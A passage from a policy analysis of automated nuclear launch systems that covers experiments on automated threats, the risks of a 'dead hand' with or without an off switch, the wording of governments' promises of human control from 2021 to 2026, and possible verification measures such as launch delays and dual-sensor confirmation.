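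In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation did not make people see Russia as significantly more threatening or significantly change their views on military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected these changes, and suggest that any nuclear threat had already pushed those opinions close to their limits.

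*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that everyone first read a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs rated how well the threat worked on a seven-point scale, averaging 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after an explicit nuclear threat and 3.0 after an automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore had a larger effect than automating it.

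The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think Russia was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Johnson had similarly suggested that leaders lose less reputation by stepping back when the danger seems to be outside both sides' control. But the 9-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

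Fear of accidents is a problem for the theory. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. On average, then, automation made the situation seem more dangerous without making obedience seem relatively safer. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still persuade a target to back down. That would make sense if NATO expected Putin to switch the system off afterwards, but a frightened NATO might try to disable it instead.

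### Making an enemy believe in the machine

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine was real, but an actual government would have to verify this itself. A state would be unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that if automated threats work, states have a reason to claim falsely that their threats are automated. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have used the system to coerce anyone who did not know about it.

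A test launch, a public announcement or reports from spies could make the claim more believable. A leader's circumstances could too, for instance if he were losing a war or were known to distrust his own military.

Claiming to have such a machine may make Putin's threat more credible even if NATO only partly believes the claim. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 40% chance that Putin would carry out the threat himself, a 95% chance that a machine would, and a 20% chance that the machine exists. The overall chance of a launch is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%, which is 11 points higher than if NATO were sure there was no machine.

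### The problem of the off switch

An enemy who believes the machine exists and works may still expect its owner to switch it off in time. Suppose again that there is a 40% chance that Putin would want to launch once NATO had crossed his line, and that 95% of his decisions take effect. If a launch needs his order, its probability is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. If it goes ahead unless he stops it, its probability is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 43%. A machine with a dependable off switch therefore adds only five percentage points to the chance of a launch, and so little to deterrence. Without a switch, a working machine would be certain to launch once NATO crossed the line, but it would also launch after any false alarm that met its conditions.

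People may not reason this way. In the second public study, which dropped the statement that a computer had the final say, automation still made the threat more believable. A leader might also find it harder to publicly cancel a launch than to avoid ordering one. Either effect would give a machine with an off switch more coercive power than the calculation implies.

If nobody can stop the machine, the risk of a mistaken launch also accumulates over time. Johnson quotes Schelling's warning that such a device could start a war if the wrong combination came up "on any given day". With a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each day, a 30-day crisis would carry a 26% chance of at least one, and the enemy could be hit even after obeying every demand. Johnson also objects on moral grounds that a war started by a machine would violate just war theory, which requires a proper authority to decide to fight.

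Successful automation would also encourage rivals to copy it. If two rivals both automated, a mistaken launch by one system would be a real attack on the other state, whose own system would retaliate as designed. Johnson compares the danger of machine-speed conflict to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. No authority can impose safeguards on all states the way one can on financial markets. Lowther and McGiffin's idea of placing missiles close to rivals would give those rivals the same reason to automate that the two writers see for the United States.

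Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate launches, even if a rival does. They recommend strengthening forces that could survive a first strike, which would give a state less reason to automate for its own defence. Strengthening these forces would do little to discourage a state that wanted to use the threat of automated launch for conquest.

### Would a leader give up the decision?

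According to AI Frontiers, no leader would hand the launch decision to a machine. Politicians trust their own judgement too much to let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Technical obstacles include deceptive inputs and a lack of real training data. Armed forces want AI for finding and hitting moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners have already chosen. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

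On this view, the main danger is that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war. An arms race in AI could leave every state feeling less secure, deception and overconfidence could lead to miscalculation, and faster weapons could leave leaders less time to think. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general, welcomes the consensus that humans should decide on a launch, but worries that it draws attention away from the risk of AI giving leaders false confidence in their information. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this risk is real, and it exists even if no one builds a dead hand.

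History partly supports the prediction. No leader is known to have let a machine launch nuclear weapons without human action. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* also considers fully autonomous nuclear systems unlikely, but treats Perimeter as a counterexample. If Podvig is right that a human order was necessary, Perimeter is a weak counterexample, because it shows that Soviet planners took automatic retaliation seriously enough to design it but then drew back.

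The historical record gives less support to the explanation that leaders are too proud to give up the decision. Eisenhower authorized commanders to act if they could not reach him, British prime ministers leave letters for submarine commanders, and Kim Jong Un's law orders an automatic strike if his command system is in danger. Pride did not prevent these arrangements, perhaps because a dead leader has no decision left to protect. AI Frontiers is more convincing about living leaders, who would have to let a machine overrule them.

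An authoritarian ruler who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine, as Blair argued Soviet leaders did, so authoritarian rulers are not clearly the least likely to automate retaliation.

The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union hid Perimeter and a secret Chinese equivalent would be unlikely to appear in published requests for proposals. Lin writes that no one has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, although Lowther and McGiffin had by then published two articles calling for a dead hand. They would probably agree with him, since in their design the president chooses the responses in advance. A leader who switched on a dead hand could use the same reasoning to claim sincerely that he had never given up the decision.

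## What promises of human control require

Whether that leader would be breaking a promise depends on how his government worded it. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. These governments have not agreed on definitions. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that one country may take human control to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop, who can only halt the machine.

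The rejected Soviet plan for Perimeter, under which a machine would launch after a set time unless somebody halted it, is a good test of a promise of human control. If the promise permits this machine, it permits negative control, whatever its drafters intended.

### Reading the texts

In a joint paper submitted to the NPT review conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning stage, and "executing" covers the transmission of orders and the launch, so the promise applies to almost the whole sequence. But an officer who watches a countdown with his hand on a halt switch is involved and has some control. The three governments could argue that the test machine complies while he is there. It no longer complies once an attack has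 killed him, because nobody is then involved.

"Critical" is also open to interpretation. A program that discards 99 alarms for every one it shows to an officer strongly influences what the president hears. Governments might disagree about whether this filtering is critical to informing a decision or is routine data processing.

States at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea used nearly the same words in their Blueprint for Action. Pakistan endorsed it, as did the three governments that wrote the 2022 paper. The Blueprint therefore has wider support, but it has the same gap, because it describes human control as "especially crucial" without promising anything specific.

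The Biden administration made a stronger promise of its own in the US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for all critical actions. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise specific targets. The test machine would break this promise because its officer can only halt a launch, not authorise one. However, the Pentagon wrote the definition for weapon systems in general. If officials read "in the loop" more loosely for nuclear command, the review would rule out negative control less clearly.

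The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to the next NPT review conference. It added that the promise would apply "in all cases" but left out the phrase "all actions critical to". The 2022 wording requires a person at every critical action, whereas the 2026 wording might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the process of informing the president and another somewhere in carrying out the order. The change may just be careless drafting.

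Congress came closest to writing positive control into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The power to halt the test machine is not enough to meet that principle, because the machine fires without any such action if nobody halts it. A lone Minuteman crew's delayed launch vote would meet it, because the crew must turn its switches before the timer starts.

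The section still has gaps. It concerns only AI, which excludes a clock wired to a transmitter and the seismic trigger that Viktor Surikov said he had designed for the Soviet Union. It does not mention the warnings on which a president bases the decision. It is also worded as what "should not" happen, and the quoted policy attaches no penalty. The law puts the human actions in the execution of a decision, and under automatic mode a machine does the executing, so a supporter of an American dead hand would have a weak argument that switching on the mode is itself a positive human action. But Congress did not specify how many actions it meant, or how close to the launch they must come.

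President Biden and Xi Jinping covered much less in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording leaves out both the warning that informs a decision and the steps that carry it out. A leader who armed the test machine on Monday could claim to have made the decision then, or on Wednesday if it launched that day because he had chosen not to halt it, and under either claim a human made the decision.

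China's own papers are looser still. Its 2021 position paper on military AI called for "human suspension at any time". The phrase describes a halt, so read on its own it presents negative control as a safeguard. But "at any time" is a demanding condition. Nobody can suspend a ballistic missile in flight, and nobody could suspend a dead hand after an attack had killed everyone with access to the switch. The phrase therefore allows a machine that people can stop, but not one designed to keep operating after they are dead.

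In its arms control paper of November 2025, China wrote that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording would permit the test machine. A government can assign responsibility after the event to someone who did nothing at the time. Preventing unauthorised actions is the "never" requirement of negative control, and if Xi had switched the machine on, its actions would be authorised.

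| Commitment | Covers warning? | Covers carrying out a launch? | Is a person who can only halt enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Arguably, while that person can act |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | No, on the Pentagon's 2012 definition |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Arguably, while that person can act |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | No, only the decision | Probably |
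| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | Yes, if AI is used | No |
| China, 2021 | Not specifically | AI weapons in general | Yes, if the halt always works |
| China, November 2025 | Not specifically | Weapons in general | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, on the Pentagon's 2012 definition |

In June 2022, Britain separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI. The word "political", which the other texts lack, suggests that an elected government, not just any human, must be in charge. This fits awkwardly with the letters of last resort, under which a naval officer may have to act on the instructions of a prime minister who has died.

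A promise that ruled out negative control would need to be more specific than any of these. For example, a government could promise that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless a person orders the launch after seeing evidence of an attack. This would apply to simple timers as well as AI, and a leader could not count a switch turned days earlier as the order. It would still permit predelegation and Winnefeld's delayed order, because in both cases someone assesses the evidence before ordering the launch. It would not help if the person giving the order approved whatever the software recommended.

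### The diplomatic record of 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of these systems and urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This wording still leaves the familiar gap, because watching a machine and being able to stop it is a form of oversight. A government could also argue that a machine switched on by its leader does not initiate anything autonomously.

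The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no state the NPT recognises as a nuclear power voted in favour. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained. Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution has still given states a platform for further talks. It also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

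Britain and France voted against a resolution on nuclear command systems that cites their own promise of human control. So did the United States, whose statement with China is also cited. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation, explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general, objected to a possible "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Governments might have had narrower objections to the nuclear resolution, which covers entire command systems and asks states to publish how they keep them under control. The votes are therefore poor evidence that anyone plans to automate launches, though they suggest that most nuclear powers want to define human control for themselves.

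One draft of the final document for the NPT review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026, called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. In the next draft, the conference president replaced this passage with a general reference to discussions about emerging technologies (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*).

Proposals for human control initially had unusually broad support. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, list the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among the supporters. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to an automated system. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and the drafters removed it. Sethi and Samudra infer that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That is possible, but Russia is the only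 objector they name on this point, and a government may object to a sentence for more ordinary reasons.

The final draft would have had no effect even with the sentence in it, because the conference adopted nothing. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure mainly to a paragraph about Iran. It also reports that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The next review conference is in 2031.

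Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under the strict oversight of its top leaders. Perimeter would meet this standard if Podvig is right that an officer has to send the launch order. The automatic version could meet it too, if Russia counted the leader's activation of the system as the decisive human judgement. In 2024 Russia had opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. The objection has some merit, but "decisive role" is no clearer.

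India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports the principle of meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use and has urged every nuclear power to endorse it. Like Biden and Xi's statement, both concern the decision and have the same weakness. The Arms Control Association's list has no such statement from Israel or North Korea. North Korea voted against both UN resolutions, and its 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system.

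The United States is unlikely to clarify its promise in a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal review because the 2018 policy was very good, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The May 2026 report therefore contains the most recent official wording. The Pentagon is revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association (2026) expects more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. If so, a president might have to make nuclear decisions during a fast conventional war, and it would be harder to keep the promise of a human in the loop "for informing" those decisions.

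As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were holding no active talks on how to put human control into practice. That may change after a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks (Open Magazine, *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’*, 2026). *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reported no immediate concrete results.

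States without nuclear weapons have continued to press those that have them. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

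### Measures that could give the promises substance

Su and colleagues recommend supporting general principles with safety standards, reliability tests and oversight mechanisms. The NPT draft that mentioned human control also called for the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and for agreements on notification and data exchange. The next draft only required the nuclear powers to "explore voluntary measures". The table compares five more specific proposals. Each affects a different part of the launch sequence, and the burden on a state depends heavily on what weapons it has.

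| Measure | Step it changes | Cost in assured retaliation | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate warning systems from launch commands | Sending the order | Almost none if people already send it; high for a state that relies on a dead hand | Almost nothing |
| Require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack | Assessing the warning | Silo missiles, if confirmation comes late or never | Whether the sensors exist |
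| Impose a delay | Between order and launch | Any weapons destroyed while waiting | Separate storage of warheads, with inspections |
| Abandon launch on warning | The leader's decision | Silo missiles, and more reliance on surviving leaders | Very little, unless the state also changes its forces |
| Train crews on machine failures | Judging the warning | Some added doubt about real attacks | Exercises, by invitation |

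To separate warning from launch, engineers would leave out any connection through which a warning computer could send a launch order. A person would have to read the warning, interpret it and enter the codes. In Blair's timetable, the president and the war room already do this, so the United States would give up almost nothing. A state with an automatic system would lose its ability to retaliate if nobody survived to send the order. In the earlier model, this could roughly halve the chance of retaliation.

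This measure rules out automatic launch more directly than the other four but is also the hardest to verify. An inspector who found two unconnected systems in one bunker would learn nothing about the next bunker, and technicians could connect the systems after he left. Few governments would let a rival examine their launch circuits, since the rival might learn how to disable them.

**Confirmation by different sensors.** The United States already waits for both satellites and radars to detect an attack before launching silo missiles on warning. If each kind of sensor detects 95% of attacks and they fail independently, both will detect about 90%. In the remaining cases, the silo missiles would not launch on warning, but submarines could still retaliate after the first explosions. If each kind raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100, both will do so on 1 day in 10,000. That benefit disappears if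 one fault can affect both, as a training tape can, or if software combines the readings before anyone sees them separately.

Foreign governments can photograph large radars and track satellites, so they can tell whether a state is able to follow this rule, but not whether it would. A government that waited for both sensors in peacetime might settle for one in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

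In Blair's timetable, the last silo launch comes at most three minutes before the first Russian warheads arrive. Rules that delayed crews by more than three minutes would leave some missiles in their silos when the warheads arrived.

How much a state risks by delaying the launch of its silo-based missiles depends on the rest of its arsenal. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 600 on hidden submarines, and an attack destroys nine-tenths of the silos while it waits. It would still have 640 warheads, enough to devastate any attacker. A state with 100 warheads, all in silos, would have 10 left. The second state has much more reason to refuse a delay, although a leader with only minutes to decide may also have a greater need for one.

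A delay also requires a rule for what happens when it ends. Winnefeld's version puts the waiting period under negative control, so the order takes effect unless someone cancels it. If someone has to confirm the order instead, retaliation depends on that person surviving. Section 1638 seems to allow both, since a president would have given an order either way.

Outsiders could verify a launch delay that came from storing warheads away from their missiles, but not one written into software. Inspectors under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, used to count the warheads on selected missiles. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so a new agreement would have to restore that access. In a crisis, however, each side might see the other's convoys returning warheads to the missiles and hurry to do the same.

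If leaders abandoned launch on warning and waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, they would nearly eliminate the danger from false alarms that Barrett and colleagues estimated, whether the alarms came from satellites or software. They would risk losing about as many silo missiles as they would with a delay, since an attacker could destroy the missiles before anyone fired them.

A promise not to launch on warning can also weaken negative control. A leader who has made that promise must expect that he may be dead when the time comes to retaliate, which gives him more reason to want predelegation or a system like Perimeter. A state that abandoned launch on warning without protecting its command posts and successors might end up relying more on machines.

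A rival would have little reason to believe the promise on its own, because a government could break it within minutes. The promise would be more believable if the state had also removed the warheads from its silo missiles or scrapped the missiles, because it would then have less to lose by waiting.

A state could also train its crews on machine failures. In the experiment described earlier, people who had seen an AI adviser fail once launched about as rarely as people with no adviser. Such training sacrifices no missiles, but crews might also learn to doubt a correct warning. Suppose it cuts the chance that a leader believes a false alarm from 10% to 2%, but raises the chance that he doubts a real attack from 2% to 6%. If 95% of decisions take effect, the chance of launching after a false alarm falls from 9.5% to 1.9%, while the chance of launching after a real warning falls from 93% to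 89%. A state with submarines at sea could recover most of that loss, because its submarines could still launch after explosions had confirmed the attack.

States could invite one another's officers to watch these exercises, or exchange lists of past false alarms, without revealing any codes. The visitors would see an exercise prepared for them, so they could not tell how the same crew would respond to an unexpected alarm. The lists might be more useful, because an officer who knew that a rival's satellites had mistaken sunlight for missiles would have a reason to check his own system for the same fault.
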